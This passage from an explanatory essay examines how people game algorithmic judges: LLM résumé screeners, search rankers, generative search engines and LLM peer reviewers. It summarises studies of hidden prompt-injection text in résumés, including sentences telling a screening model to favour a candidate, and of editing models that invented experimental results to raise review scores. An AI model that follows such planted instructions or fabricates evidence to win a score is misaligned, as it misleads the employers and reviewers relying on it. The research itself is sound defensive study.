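| Remove experience of linking programs | −1.7 | −5.5 | −3.8 | −10.7 |
| Remove automated testing | −1.7 | +2.0 | +0.7 | −3.7 |
| Add Docker, a tool for packaging software | +2.1 | +1.5 | +0.8 | +1.7 |

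An applicant who practised on DeepSeek would conclude that linking programs matters most and that mentioning automated testing lowers her score by two points. If she cut the line about testing and the employer used GPT-OSS, she would lose nearly four points for omitting something the advert had asked for. The small gains from removing it may be noise, since Roy and colleagues give no margins of error for these estimates. The direction of an edit's effect was more consistent across models than its size. Stating a relevant qualification usually helped, so applicants can fairly safely apply that lesson to a different model.

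Scores are harder to carry over from one model to another. Roy and colleagues looked for the cut-off that best reproduced each model's own yes-or-no decisions, and it was 53 for MiniMax, 56 for Nemotron and 73 for the other two. A score of 65 from a chatbot could therefore be comfortably above the cut-off or below it, depending on the model. Part of the gap may only mean that some models give higher scores and so need a higher cut-off. A keyword-counting scanner could differ from an LLM judge more than these four models differ from one another.

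### Do verdicts follow the stated qualifications?

Removing required qualifications from a résumé usually lowered its average score, but often didn't lower the rate at which the model shortlisted it in yes-or-no decisions. The table gives the number of jobs, out of 14, in which each measure fell.

| Model | Score, one removed | Score, three removed | Shortlisting, one removed | Shortlisting, three removed |
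|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M3 | 12 | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11 | 14 | 7 | 12 |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | 11 | 14 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14 | 14 | 10 | 11 |

MiniMax gave the software engineer's complete résumé an average score of 72.0. Removing three of the required qualifications lowered the average to 59.5, and adding three desirable ones raised it to 81.2, but the model shortlisted every version every time. An applicant who saw only whether they were shortlisted would have concluded that none of these qualifications mattered. Students have the same problem with rounded essay scores.

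The models can respond only to what a résumé states. An applicant who adds a line about database experience would gain the same points whether she had forgotten to mention it or is lying. A stated qualification is therefore a proxy feature too, and the filter depends on applicants' honesty, or on a later interview, to keep it connected to real ability.

Roy and colleagues set the models' randomness to zero, but they report only the average of the 20 answers to each request, not the spread. The answers to at least one request must have varied, because 20 identical whole-number scores can't average 59.5.

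Their test for bias gives another hint. They put different surnames on the same résumés, some associated with disadvantaged Indian castes, and found no significant overall difference in scores. But GPT-OSS gave one weakened résumé a 55 under one surname and a 78 under another, after giving the complete version an 85 under both. The researchers picked this example because the gap was large, so typical gaps are presumably smaller.

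The result also depends partly on the order in which résumés are compared, which an applicant can't know or control. When the models compared two résumés side by side, they chose the stronger one more often if it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek and Nemotron chose it less than half the time (ties were possible).

### Hidden text in real résumés

Some applicants add text to their résumés that software reads but people can't see. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, searched 196,682 résumés for such text. All came from the recruitment software company hireEZ, which took part in the research. Of these, 83,277 were from July 2024 to November 2025 and came from a product that matches applicants to jobs. The other 113,405 came from employers' applicant-tracking systems and went back to July 2019.

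Zhang and colleagues' detector flagged 2,030 résumés, or about 1%. Their manual checks suggest that about one flag in seven was a false alarm, so this count isn't quite the conservative lower bound they call it. The detector may also have missed many résumés with hidden text. They inspected 100 résumés that two detectors had both passed and found no hidden text, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of 2 or 3% among the tens of thousands they didn't inspect.

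In more than 90% of the flagged résumés, the hidden text was extra skills, experience or requirements from the job advert, apparently meant for keyword matching. Based on the shares in each set, only about 140 of the résumés, or roughly one in 1,400, contained hidden instructions to a language model.

Hidden text is also older than LLM judges. In the employers' systems, Zhang and colleagues found it in 0.6 to 0.8% of résumés from late 2019 to the end of 2023. The rate jumped to about 1.2% in 2024, then fell to 0.67% by late 2025. They suspect that publicity about manipulating language models caused the jump and that fear of detection caused the decline, but they didn't test either explanation. In the matching product, the number of résumés with hidden text has kept growing because more people are applying.

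No particular kind of applicant stands out. The share of résumés flagged was slightly higher among people with a master's degree than among those with a bachelor's (1.26% against 1.07% in the matching product), and higher at entry and executive level than among managers. People with a doctorate had the lowest rate, about 0.6%, but that figure comes from only 12 flagged résumés across the two sets. Technology workers had the most flagged résumés, mostly because the data included so many of them.

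Zhang and colleagues had no data on hiring outcomes, so they don't know whether any of the hidden instructions worked. The applicants probably didn't know either. All the instructions were ordinary readable sentences, unlike the strange strings that software produces when it searches for text that changes a model's verdict. This suggests that the applicants were copying advice or guessing, and hadn't refined their text through many queries.

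### When rivals use the same trick

In *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such text in a simulation. Two models ranked ten invented candidates for an IT support job over 100 rounds, with the order shuffled each time. One résumé contained an extra sentence that added no qualifications. In some rounds it praised the candidate, and in others it instructed the model to favour her. In some pools all ten candidates had five years' experience, and in others five of them had ten years.

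The table shows how many places the candidate rose on average. The second column shows the most she could have risen, assuming the models normally rank candidates strictly by experience.

| Candidate | Possible rise | DeepSeek-V3.2, praise | DeepSeek-V3.2, instruction | GPT-4o-mini, praise | GPT-4o-mini, instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an equal pool | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| More experienced, mixed pool | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
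| Less experienced, mixed pool | 7.0 | 3.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 | 2.6 |

Baxi and colleagues conclude that screening is most vulnerable when candidates are similar and few of them manipulate it. The claim about similar candidates holds for praise, but their results for instructions don't support it well. With DeepSeek, an instruction moved almost any candidate nearly as far up as possible, regardless of experience. Less experienced candidates gained the most places because they started lower. Employers should worry more about weaker candidates rising this way, since promoting one of ten equal candidates is unfair to the other nine but doesn't get the employer a worse employee.

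The evidence for the second part is stronger. In a pool of ten equal candidates, each gained less from the extra sentence as more of them used it, and with DeepSeek the benefit had almost disappeared when eight did. A PTE template can raise the marks of everyone who memorises it until Pearson's software detects it, but a trick for climbing a ranking loses its value as it spreads, even if the employer never notices, because only one person can be first. If only about 1% of real applicants hide text, most of those who do have few rivals doing the same.

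Baxi and colleagues used one job, one measure of quality and two older models. But in Roy and colleagues' audit of newer models, three of the four often followed instructions placed in a résumé when they had no protection. Warning the model that the résumé was untrusted stopped every attempt on GPT-OSS, while Nemotron kept following the instructions even under a stronger defence. An applicant can't tell which model or defence she faces, and her inserted instructions may be detected, because hireEZ now uses Zhang and colleagues' detectors in its products.

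### What people think AI wants

With so little feedback, applicants rely on what they already believe about machines. Goergen and colleagues found in 12 studies with 13,342 people that those who expected AI to assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive. In one study, 513 people imagined applying to a college and rated how analytically they approach tasks on a scale from 1 to 7. Those who expected an AI assessor rated themselves 6.00, compared with 5.59 for those who expected a person.

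Goergen and colleagues also ran an experiment with real applicants. They advertised the same event-planning job twice on Upwork, a platform for freelancers. One advert said that AI would assess the applications, and the other said that a person would. The 278 applicants rated themselves from strongly intuitive (1) to strongly analytical (7). The average was 4.41 among those told that AI would assess them and 4.02 among those told that a person would. The difference was modest, and the researchers acknowledge that they couldn't guarantee applicants were randomly assigned to the two adverts.

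Another study asked some people to describe themselves without being assessed. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking, compared with 5.60 with a human assessor and 5.85 with AI. So people described themselves as more analytical when they were being assessed, especially by AI. If an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would have passed only under AI assessment. Some of them would have crossed that threshold even without a change of assessor, since people rarely give identical answers several days apart.

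These people assumed that AI scores analytical candidates higher, much as some PTE candidates assume that a computer scores a robotic voice higher. None of them had learnt it from a score. In a further experiment, the researchers asked participants to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and the shift towards analytical traits disappeared. Whether acting on the assumption helps an applicant depends on what the employer's filter rewards. An event planner who hides her intuition from a filter that rewards social skills gains nothing and may lose the job.

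Applicants who only suspect that an AI is judging them may not change their behaviour much. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had just completed a game-based hiring test. The company hadn't told them who or what would judge them, but most suspected an algorithm. Those with stronger suspicions reported adapting their behaviour more, but the correlation was only 0.12.

### Freelancers and a hidden score

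Freelancers on a large online labour platform got far more feedback than job applicants do, and still couldn't work out what the platform rewarded. *The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) draws on more than three years of interviews, archival records and Rahman's own observations as a registered user. *How We Respond To Being Judged By Algorithms At Work* (Gaskell) reports that the platform used to calculate ratings from clients' marks, giving larger projects more weight. Nearly everyone had close to five stars. People can game such a rating by pleasing or paying off the client. Freelancers told researchers writing for the *Journal of Management Studies* that they had accepted lower pay in exchange for good reviews.

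The platform then switched to a score with a secret formula, and far fewer freelancers got top marks. In *opaque algorithms are creating an invisible cage for platform workers* (Marxist Sociology Blog, 2021), Rahman reports that when a project ended, some scores rose, some didn't move, and others fell although nothing seemed to have gone wrong. Even the most successful freelancers couldn't explain the changes. One asked, "how are you supposed to improve?" and compared the experience to getting a grade based on unknown criteria.

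Each project had a different client and different work, so a freelancer could never change one thing and hold the rest constant. Comparing notes didn't help much, because when someone thought she had found a rule, the scoring formula had changed or other freelancers had seen it behave differently. In his doctoral thesis, *Invisible cages*, Rahman (2019) calls the result "superstitious reactivity", because people could never check whether anything they did had affected their success. His interviews show that freelancers felt unable to learn the formula, but they don't rule out that someone could have learnt it, for instance by collecting thousands of freelancers' scores.

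Some freelancers experimented to raise their scores, while others did less on the platform. In Gaskell's account, highly rated freelancers who depended on the platform tended to experiment if their score had recently fallen and to avoid risks if it hadn't. According to Rahman's summary, dependent freelancers whose scores had dropped also tried to take clients off the platform, at the risk of suspension. Experimenting is riskier for a freelancer than for a student who makes her practice essay worse to see what happens, because every future client sees the lower score if the experiment fails.

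## What do web publishers learn from search rankings?

The ranking rule is secret, but web publishers, unlike freelancers with a hidden score, can see what higher-ranked rivals do differently. They can type in a search phrase, look at the order of the results and read every page that ranks above their own.

A ranking can also carry more information than a score. Five pages can appear in 120 different orders, so a ranking of them carries up to log₂ 120 ≈ 6.9 bits, compared with 2.58 bits for a score from 1 to 6.

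### Fifty-two students compete for first place

On the real web, pages, rivals and the ranking rule all change at once, so it is hard to tell what publishers are responding to. In *Information Retrieval Meets Game Theory* (2017), Raifer, Raiber and colleagues instead ran competitions among 52 students in a course on search technology. Each student wrote texts of up to 150 words for three of 31 search phrases, such as "used car parts" and "cheap internet". Usually five students competed for each phrase, all starting from the same example text. The competition ran for eight rounds, and between rounds students saw the ranking and their rivals' texts and could revise their own. High ranks earned extra credit in the exam.

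The ranker was LambdaMART, a machine-learning method that here combined 25 features of a text, such as how many of the search words it contained and how varied its vocabulary was. Students didn't know the features, but they knew that the ranker penalised keyword stuffing (cramming in search words) and that copying a whole text would put them last. They were allowed to copy parts of a text.

First place changed hands often, and only two students never won a round. Raifer and colleagues looked at texts that had lost at least four rounds in a row before winning. These texts had gradually become more like the earlier winners on each feature. For example, texts that started with a smaller share of search words than the winner increased that share.

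This comparison includes only losers who eventually won, so it doesn't show that losers in general copied. In a more informative test, the researchers trained a program to predict which loser would take first place next, using only how each text had changed and how closely it resembled the last winner. When the winner changed, the program picked the new one about 75% of the time, compared with 24% for a random guess. Texts that resembled the last winner were more likely to win. Adding search words also helped, whether or not the last winner had used them.

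### Why copying makes sense when the rule is secret

Suppose the ranker looks only at the share of a text's words that are search words. A student's text has 3% and the winner's has 6%. She assumes that there is some best value, and that a text scores worse the further it is from that value on either side. She can then reason as follows:

1. The best value must be above 3%. If it were 3% or less, the winner's 6% would have scored worse than her text.
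2. Staying at 3% or going lower will therefore lose again if the winner changes nothing.
3. Any value above 3% could be the best one, and she has no way of telling which is more likely.
4. Larger edits take more work, so she makes a small one, in the winner's direction.

Raifer and colleagues prove a general version of this using the idea of regret:

regret = best payoff she could have had if she had known the rule − payoff she got

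A player who follows the minimax-regret principle chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Any value a losing student picks could fail to win, but she can limit her wasted effort by picking the nearest value that might still win. The winner has no reason to change anything. If everyone behaves this way, nobody can reduce their own worst-case regret by changing strategy. The students' behaviour fits both predictions, since losers moved gradually towards winners and winners tended to leave their texts alone.

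The proof shows that copying is a reasonable strategy, but not necessarily the best one. It assumes that each feature has a single best value, which isn't true of LambdaMART. Raifer and colleagues answer that students didn't know this and could only act on what they believed. The proof also assumes that players know nothing else about the ranker, but students on a search course could make some good guesses.

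### Copying a page about pirates

People who copy a winner without knowing why it won may copy the wrong thing. Goren and Tennenholtz (2021) tested this with 100 students in *Driving the Herd*. Two students competed for each search phrase over five rounds, alongside texts from the 2017 competition, which the students believed live rivals had written. In many of the contests, the researchers planted their own text in first place regardless of its score.

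For the search phrase "barbados", the students knew that the searcher wanted the island's history. In one contest the planted text was about two pirates. In another it was two sentences long. In a third it was relevant but used the name Bimshire instead of the search word.

Students imitated all three kinds of text planted at the top of the rankings. When the planted text was off topic, human annotators rated the students' own texts as much less relevant than before. When it was very short (30 words on average), students shortened theirs for four rounds. When it lacked the search words, students removed search words from their own texts, although they had learnt that search engines reward them. This ranker did too, so some of these students probably dropped in the rankings. They began putting the words back in the last round or two.

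Economists call this an information cascade, in which people set aside what they know because others seem to have succeeded by doing something else. Similarly, some PTE candidates put on an accent because a friend who did so passed. The experiment partly exaggerates the danger, because no rival could overtake the planted text. But a ranker with a real quirk, such as a preference for short pages, would keep putting misleading examples at the top for much longer than five rounds.

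### Three search phrases at once

Real pages usually compete for several search phrases. *Competitive Retrieval* (Nachimovsky and Raiber, 2024) shows that this can make competition endless, even when publishers know the ranking rule. Suppose two publishers compete for three phrases, and a page ranks best for a phrase when it devotes 60% of its text to that phrase. No page can therefore rank best for all three.

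| Move | Publisher A's page | Publisher B's page | Who leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60%, 40%, 0% | 0%, 50%, 50% | B, on two phrases |
| A rewrites | 40%, 60%, 0% | 0%, 50%, 50% | A, on two phrases |
| B rewrites | 40%, 60%, 0% | 50%, 0%, 50% | B, on two phrases |

Whoever is behind can always rewrite and take the lead. With m phrases and n publishers, where n is smaller than m, a stable arrangement exists only if the ideal share p is small enough:

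p ≤ 1 / ⌈2m/n − 1⌉

The brackets mean rounding up. For two publishers and three phrases the limit is 50%, so no arrangement is stable if the ideal share is 60%. If there are at least as many publishers as phrases, a stable arrangement always exists, because publishers can specialise. They may still never reach it if each one only responds to the others' latest pages.

Nachimovsky and Raiber then ran competitions with 84 students over ten rounds, using 30 topics with three search phrases each. Unlike in 2017, winners kept changing their texts, which the researchers link to their theory. But each contest had five competitors for three phrases, so by their own result a stable arrangement existed. They also offer a simpler explanation, that a student who ranked first for one phrase was still trying to win the other two.

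Some contests used LambdaMART and others used BERT, the neural language model from the hotel-review experiment. The table shows how many of the three phrases each winning text won.

| Phrases won | LambdaMART, no AI tools | LambdaMART, AI tools | BERT, no AI tools | BERT, AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 17.7% | 17.9% | 65.7% | 62.9% |
| Two | 15.2% | 17.0% | 27.6% | 28.5% |
| All three | 67.0% | 65.1% | 6.7% | 8.6% |

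BERT's rankings depended much more than LambdaMART's on how the searcher phrased the topic. If a student's text ranked first for one phrasing, the student could usually expect it to rank first for the others under LambdaMART, but not under BERT.

Students copied winners in all four versions of the contest. Those who could use generative AI tools wrote texts that were less similar to both the winners and the losers of the previous round. Still, 24 of the 44 prompts that students shared included at least one winning text from the round before. The similarity measure compares words, so it would largely fail to detect a winner's ideas once a language model had reworded them.

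### Does this happen on the real web?

Vasilisky, Tennenholtz and Kurland (2020), in *Studying Ranking-Incentivized Web Dynamics*, looked for the same pattern in archived web pages. They ranked pages from a 2009 snapshot of the web for 200 search phrases, kept the top 50 or so for each, and collected monthly versions of these pages from 2008. About three-quarters of the 9,986 pages had at least one earlier version. Over time, the pages gained words from the search phrases. Pages that reached first place after at least three months out of it had become more similar to the previous month's top-ranked page.

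This is weak evidence of copying. Vasilisky and colleagues computed the rankings themselves with a simple word-matching formula, so the pages' owners never saw them, and nobody knows whether the owners cared about these phrases. The result could also come partly from how the researchers selected pages. They chose pages that matched the phrases well in 2009, so earlier versions would tend to match less well even if the owners had edited at random. Two pages that both score highly for "barbados" will also share some words whether or not anyone copied. Finally, publishers edit pages for ordinary reasons, such as updating facts, and Nachimovsky, Tennenholtz and Kurland note in *A Multi-Agent Perspective on Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) that these edits are hard to distinguish from strategic ones.

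Web publishers try to raise their search rankings, a practice called search engine optimisation (SEO). *Ranking-Incentivized Quality Preserving Content Modification* (Goren and Tennenholtz, 2020) describes the usual division between "white hat" methods, which help a page rank for searches it really answers, and "black hat" methods, such as spam.

Publishers get slower and messier feedback than the students did. After editing a page, a publisher has to wait for the search engine to index the new version. By then, rivals may have edited their pages, and the search company may have changed how it ranks pages, as Google did with a major update in August 2024. Publishers can probably learn more by reading the pages ranked above theirs than by experimenting, which would make copying even more attractive than in the classroom.

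### Getting into AI-written answers

Search engines now also write answers themselves. Google introduced AI Overviews in May 2024. These AI-written summaries link to sources and appear above the other results. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) estimates that they reduced search traffic to English Wikipedia by about 5%, compared with the same articles in German and French. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey of premium publishers in which the median fall in visits from Google search was 10% over eight weeks in mid-2025, compared with a year earlier. The survey has no comparison group, so other causes may have contributed.

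Publishers have a reason to learn what gets a page cited in AI-generated answers. Marketers often promise visibility gains of "up to 40%". *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (Martinez, 2026), a review of 45 studies, traces this figure to a 2024 simulation by Aggarwal and colleagues. In the simulation, a language model wrote an answer from five web pages, then wrote another after software edited one of them. Adding quotations raised the edited page's share of the answer, with earlier passages counting for more, from 19.3% to 27.2%. Stuffing the page with keywords lowered its share to 17.7%.

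The 27.2% is about 41% more than 19.3%, but it applies only to pages the model has already received. A publisher first has to get the search engine to find the page, and Martinez notes that edits meant to attract citations can make that harder. The five shares must also add up to 100%, so one page can gain only if others lose. When the edit added references, the page in fifth place gained 115% and the page in first place lost 30%.

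Publishers have difficulty learning from their own citations because the sources an engine cites change from run to run. In a 45-day study of four engines described by Martinez, only about 34 to 42% of all the sources an engine cited for the same question on two consecutive days appeared on both. Repeating a question within 24 hours gave similar figures. A publisher who edits a page and finds it cited the next day therefore has little evidence that the edit helped. The researchers suggest asking each question seven or eight times, though they tested only a small set of Swiss questions. Lessons from one engine may also not apply to another. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that the sources used by Google's Gemini chatbot and AI Overviews were less similar to each other than either's were to ordinary Google results.

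Martinez found no technique with a stable, long-term effect on whether several engines find a page. The best measured evidence of what publishers have done concerns other choices, such as whether to admit AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) followed 30 large newspaper sites, mainly up to May 2024. About 75% of them told these crawlers not to visit. In the six weeks after a site did this, its visits fell by about 7% relative to sites that hadn't, with a plausible range from almost nothing to 14%. After about 20 weeks, the effect was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Some publishers later let the crawlers back in.

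Interactive elements on the newspapers' pages increased by 68% relative to retail websites, though the newspapers didn't respond by publishing more text. Zhao and Berman interpret the increase as a move towards content that language models can't easily reproduce. But advertising and tracking components also increased, by 50%, so the newspapers may partly have been trying to earn more from each visitor. Either way, they were trying to depend less on AI answers, and the study doesn't show anyone learning how to appear in those answers through repeated edits.

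### Better pages or more of the same?

Competing for rank doesn't reliably make individual pages worse. In the 2017 competition, the share of relevant texts fell over the eight rounds, and Raifer and colleagues attribute the drop to SEO. But from the second round on, they also rewarded students for moving away from the relevant example that every student started with, and some students did so by adding noise or irrelevant material. In the 2024 competitions, which had no such reward, more than 97% of students' texts got a relevant rating from at least two of three annotators.

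Copying can even make a page more useful. In a simulation, Goren and Tennenholtz used software to revise students' texts from the 2017 competition by replacing one sentence with a sentence from a higher-ranked rival. Annotators judged 99% of the software's versions relevant, compared with 80% of the students' own revisions. The software's versions also ranked higher in groups of five, averaging 2.7 against 3.3 for the students' revisions, and the two did not differ significantly in quality.

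If five pages about Barbados all copy the top-ranked page's paragraph on the flag, each may become a better page, but someone who reads all five learns less because they repeat the same text. In the planted-text experiment, students who saw a top text about one aspect of a topic shifted their own texts towards that aspect. A search engine that judges each page separately can reward every one of these changes and end up with a poorer collection to search.

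Language models acting as publishers also produce increasingly similar texts. In *CSP*, Mordo, Kordonsky and colleagues (2025) simulated ranking competitions in which small language models wrote all the texts, and compared some of these competitions with a contest between students. Winning texts became more alike from round to round in both, but the models' texts were less varied than the students'. With one model, only about half of the texts in each ranking were still unique in the later rounds.

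This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that students with AI tools copied less closely. The results may differ because each simulated contest used copies of one model with almost identical instructions, while the students chose their own prompts. If many publishers used the same model and prompt, real pages might look more like the simulated ones.

Competing for several search phrases may work against the narrowing of vocabulary. In 2017, when students wrote for one phrase, texts rising to first place often became less varied in vocabulary. Such texts became longer and more varied in 2024, when there were three phrases to cover.

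## How does gaming change when the judge is a language model?

An author who asks a language model to review her paper gets a score and a list of the paper's weaknesses, whereas a publisher whose page drops in the search rankings has to guess why. She can usually run the same model, or a similar one, as often as she likes, though the score may vary between runs on the same paper. Because the model processes the paper as language, she can also add sentences meant to sway the verdict directly.

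Much of the evidence comes from scientific peer review, where language models are already common. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) reports that a detector classified 21% of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as fully AI-generated. Authors therefore have good reason to wonder how a language model would judge their papers.

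### Comments that name the faults

A score from 1 to 5 carries at most 2.32 bits of information, and often much less. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026), one LLM judge gave 192 of 298 texts a 5, and its scores carried about 1.56 bits each. A written comment that a paper never compares its method with earlier ones could save the author many queries to the judge, because it identifies the fault and implies the remedy.

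That only helps if the comment is right. Kumar and colleagues tested this in a simulation where language models revised their answers after feedback from an LLM judge. Automatic checks, not the judge, determined whether the answers had improved. In the main task, the models had written 1,080 responses to instructions with 1,664 checkable requirements, such as length, format and keywords. A well-informed judge received the instructions and the response, while a poorly informed one received only the response. The other two tasks were question answering, where the poorly informed judge lacked the source text, and arithmetic, where it lacked the problem.

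| After one revision | Requirements met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic solved correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revising | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Poorly informed judge | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Well-informed judge | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Told to revise, no comments | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Perfectly accurate report | 90% | 81% | 91% |

Following the poorly informed judge's comments fixed 90 failures but broke 331 requirements that the responses had already met. The judge had wrongly criticised 185 of these, and the other 146 broke as side effects of other edits. Models that were only told to revise, with no comments, did far better on this task. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the cycle on 300 of the responses, the poorly informed judge did more damage each time, and the share of requirements met fell from 85% to 68% over three rounds.

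A judge that knows nothing about the instructions is an extreme case. In a more realistic version, the judge saw the user's request without its specific requirements, and the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points. The evidence from the other two tasks is weaker. On questions, revising with the poorly informed judge's comments did about as badly as revising without any comments. The small loss in arithmetic could be due to chance.

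Giving the judge good information did not guarantee better answers. Comments from Gemini 2.5 Flash, the well-informed judge in the table, were hardly better than no comments on the main task, but Claude Haiku 4.5 improved the answers on all three tasks when it had the same information. On the 300 responses, written comments led to a larger gain than a bare score (5.9 points versus 3.6), but the models also gained 5.9 points when they revised without feedback.

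None of this is gaming, since nobody was trying to raise the judge's score, but it shows a risk for people who practise on a chatbot. A student who pastes in her essay without the assignment will get advice from a judge that can't check the essay against it. She may handle bad advice better than the models did. The models damaged correct work even though they had access to the instructions, whereas the students who used Pigai ignored most of its optional suggestions.

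### Practising on the same model

A job applicant can test a résumé on a scanner, but the scanner may not resemble the employer's filter. An author facing an LLM judge can often test her work on a much closer match, because many models are free to download and anybody can pay to use most of the others. If she knows both the model and its prompt, she can run the same judge herself and get the same scores, apart from random variation.

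A different model can also be a useful guide to how the judge will score. Baumann and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 ICLR papers, and the two models' scores had a correlation of 0.49, compared with only 0.18 for pairs of human reviewers across the whole conference. They argue that this makes LLM judges more dangerous to rely on, because tricks don't transfer from one human reviewer to the next but may transfer from one model to many others.

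They probably exaggerate the contrast, since human readers share some of the same weaknesses. The experienced essay raters in Fleckenstein and colleagues' analysis, for instance, all seem to have favoured longer essays. An author can also learn from a correlation of 0.49 which papers tend to get high scores, but not which edits will raise a paper's score. In Roy and colleagues' résumé audit, the same edit could have a far larger effect on one model than on another.

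A judge's scores can depend as much on the prompt as on the model. In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) had six language models review 984 papers submitted to computational linguistics conferences, using five prompts that ranged from a bare request for a review to detailed instructions for a strict senior reviewer. On accepted papers, GPT-5.4-mini's scores differed from the average human score by 0.58 points on a scale from 1 to 5 with one prompt, and by 0.88 on average across all five. An author who guesses the model correctly but not the prompt may be practising on a judge much stricter or more lenient than the real one.

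### One paper, several scores

Hatzel and colleagues also measured how much an LLM judge's score varies when the paper and prompt stay the same. They had four downloadable models score every paper three times with each prompt. In 40.5% of cases, at least one of the three scores differed from the others, and in 22.1% the highest and lowest were more than half a point apart. The table gives the results for the prompt they later used in their editing experiment.

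| Model | Papers whose three scores differed | Papers with scores over half a point apart |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 21.2% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 35.8% | 7.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.5% | 12.4% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 79.1% | 20.1% |

This prompt allowed half points. When another prompt required whole numbers, Qwen gave differing scores to fewer papers (60.8%), but every difference was at least a full point. Coarse scores hide small variations and exaggerate those that cross a boundary, much as rounding did for the student whose 2.7 became a 3.

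Hatzel and colleagues ran the models at a setting that makes their output fairly random, and a less random setting would presumably reduce the variation. Human reviewers are also inconsistent, and different people's scores for the same paper had a correlation of only 0.26 in this collection. But while nobody can collect ten human reviews of an unchanged paper in an afternoon, it is easy to get ten from an LLM judge and report the best score, which luck alone will raise.

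Random variation in its scores makes a judge harder to learn from, but an author with her own copy of the judge can use a short program to score each version dozens of times and compare the averages. A student who has to upload every draft by hand is unlikely to do that.

### Ten rounds of review and editing

*Review Arcade* is the largest test so far of whether repeated feedback from an LLM judge can raise a paper's score. It is a simulation, in which Qwen did both the reviewing and the editing. The papers came from 2024 and 2025, and about a third of them had been rejected. Each one went through the same cycle ten times:

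1. Qwen reviewed the paper, listing strengths and weaknesses and giving an overall score from 1 to 5.
2. Qwen then chose one type of edit from a list and proposed a change meant to answer the review.
3. A third prompt to Qwen checked that the edit was of a permitted type and that the passage it replaced was really in the paper. If not, the paper stayed as it was for that round.

Hatzel and colleagues tried three sets of instructions for the editor. The first allowed only cosmetic changes. The second, adapted from Baumann and colleagues' prompt, neither forbade nor encouraged deeper changes. The third told the editor to get the paper accepted at any cost, and its list of edits included inventing results. For comparison, they also had Qwen score the unedited papers ten times. The table compares first and last scores.

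| Treatment | Score fell | Score unchanged | Score rose | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits, only rescoring | 28% | 45% | 27% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic edits | 22% | 42% | 36% | 0.20 |
| Adapted prompt | 25% | 44% | 31% | 0.07 |
| Anything goes | 28% | 36% | 36% | 0.10 |

Cosmetic editing raised the scores of 354 papers (36%), but rescoring alone raised 267 (first row). Random variation would therefore have produced about three-quarters as many increases. The edits did have a real effect, because they also reduced the number of scores that fell, from 277 to 220.

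The last column divides the average change by the standard deviation of the changes. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.20 is a small effect. The effect was larger for rejected papers (0.32) than for accepted ones (0.13). After cosmetic editing, 42% of the rejected papers scored higher and 19% scored lower. Rejected papers tended to be shorter. They may also have been less polished, which would have left the editor more to tidy up.

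Allowing the editor to cheat didn't help much, though the percentages in the last row fit a sample of 660 papers, not 984, so that comparison is a little rough. The editor mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had carried out. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that the next review may have criticised these additions for contradicting other parts of the paper. They also suspect that the model's safety training kept it from inventing convincing evidence. A human author intent on fraud would have no such training and might commit it more consistently.

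The cosmetic instructions beat the adapted prompt even though both allowed the same types of edit. This may be partly because the editor restructured text more often under the cosmetic instructions. The result also suggests that the size of the effect depends on details of wording that no author could predict.

No human reviewer marked the edited papers, so it is unclear whether the higher scores resulted from gaming. Most of the cosmetic edits were clarifications, which explained an existing point without adding information. Reviewers are supposed to reward clear writing, among other things, and a human might well have preferred the edited version. Hatzel and colleagues say they can't tell, and call for a study in which people review both versions.

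Qwen's scores also predicted human scores poorly before any editing. Averaged over the five prompts, they missed the mean human score by 0.74 points, while giving every paper a 2.5 would have missed by only 0.68. Their correlation with human scores was 0.28, about as high as between two people, but that figure compares Qwen with whichever human reviewer came closest, so it overstates the agreement.

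LLM judges can do much better on other kinds of text. No More Marking's *Can you find the AI howler?* reports 80 to 85% agreement between human and AI judgements of school writing. The organisation reviewed all the big disagreements and had so far attributed every one to human error, but it runs such assessments, so it was evaluating its own service. As with e-rater, agreement on honest work doesn't show how well a judge copes with people who try to fool it.

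### A single rewrite for 25 cents

Baumann and colleagues got larger gains with less effort. They gave a language model the full text of a paper and an AI-written review, and asked for a new version that would score 10 out of 10. This cost about $0.25 per paper. They tested 60 ICLR papers with all 24 combinations of four prompts, two rewriting models and three reviewing models. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10, and in nearly every combination, a gain that large had less than a one in a thousand chance of occurring by luck. With only 60 papers, that would require an average gain of roughly 0.4 standard deviations, about twice the effect of ten rounds of cosmetic editing in *Review Arcade*.

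Both rewriting models came from OpenAI, but scores also rose, by a smaller amount, when Anthropic's Claude was the reviewer. This supports the worry that tricks that work on one company's models can also work on another's.

Baumann and colleagues describe the changes as mainly cosmetic. On average, the rewrites added 52 hedging words such as "may" and "suggests" to each paper and removed 29. They also added 34 emphatic words such as "robust" and removed 23. The researchers read five rewritten papers whose scores had risen by at least a point. Most of the changes in these papers were also stylistic, but one paper had gained a section of made-up experimental results, and another had gained a theorem with no proof.

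The instructions help explain this. They required the rewriting model to address every weakness, add missing content and deepen the analysis, without giving it any new data. Hatzel and colleagues point out that such a prompt encourages substantial changes, so the gain of 0.45 doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

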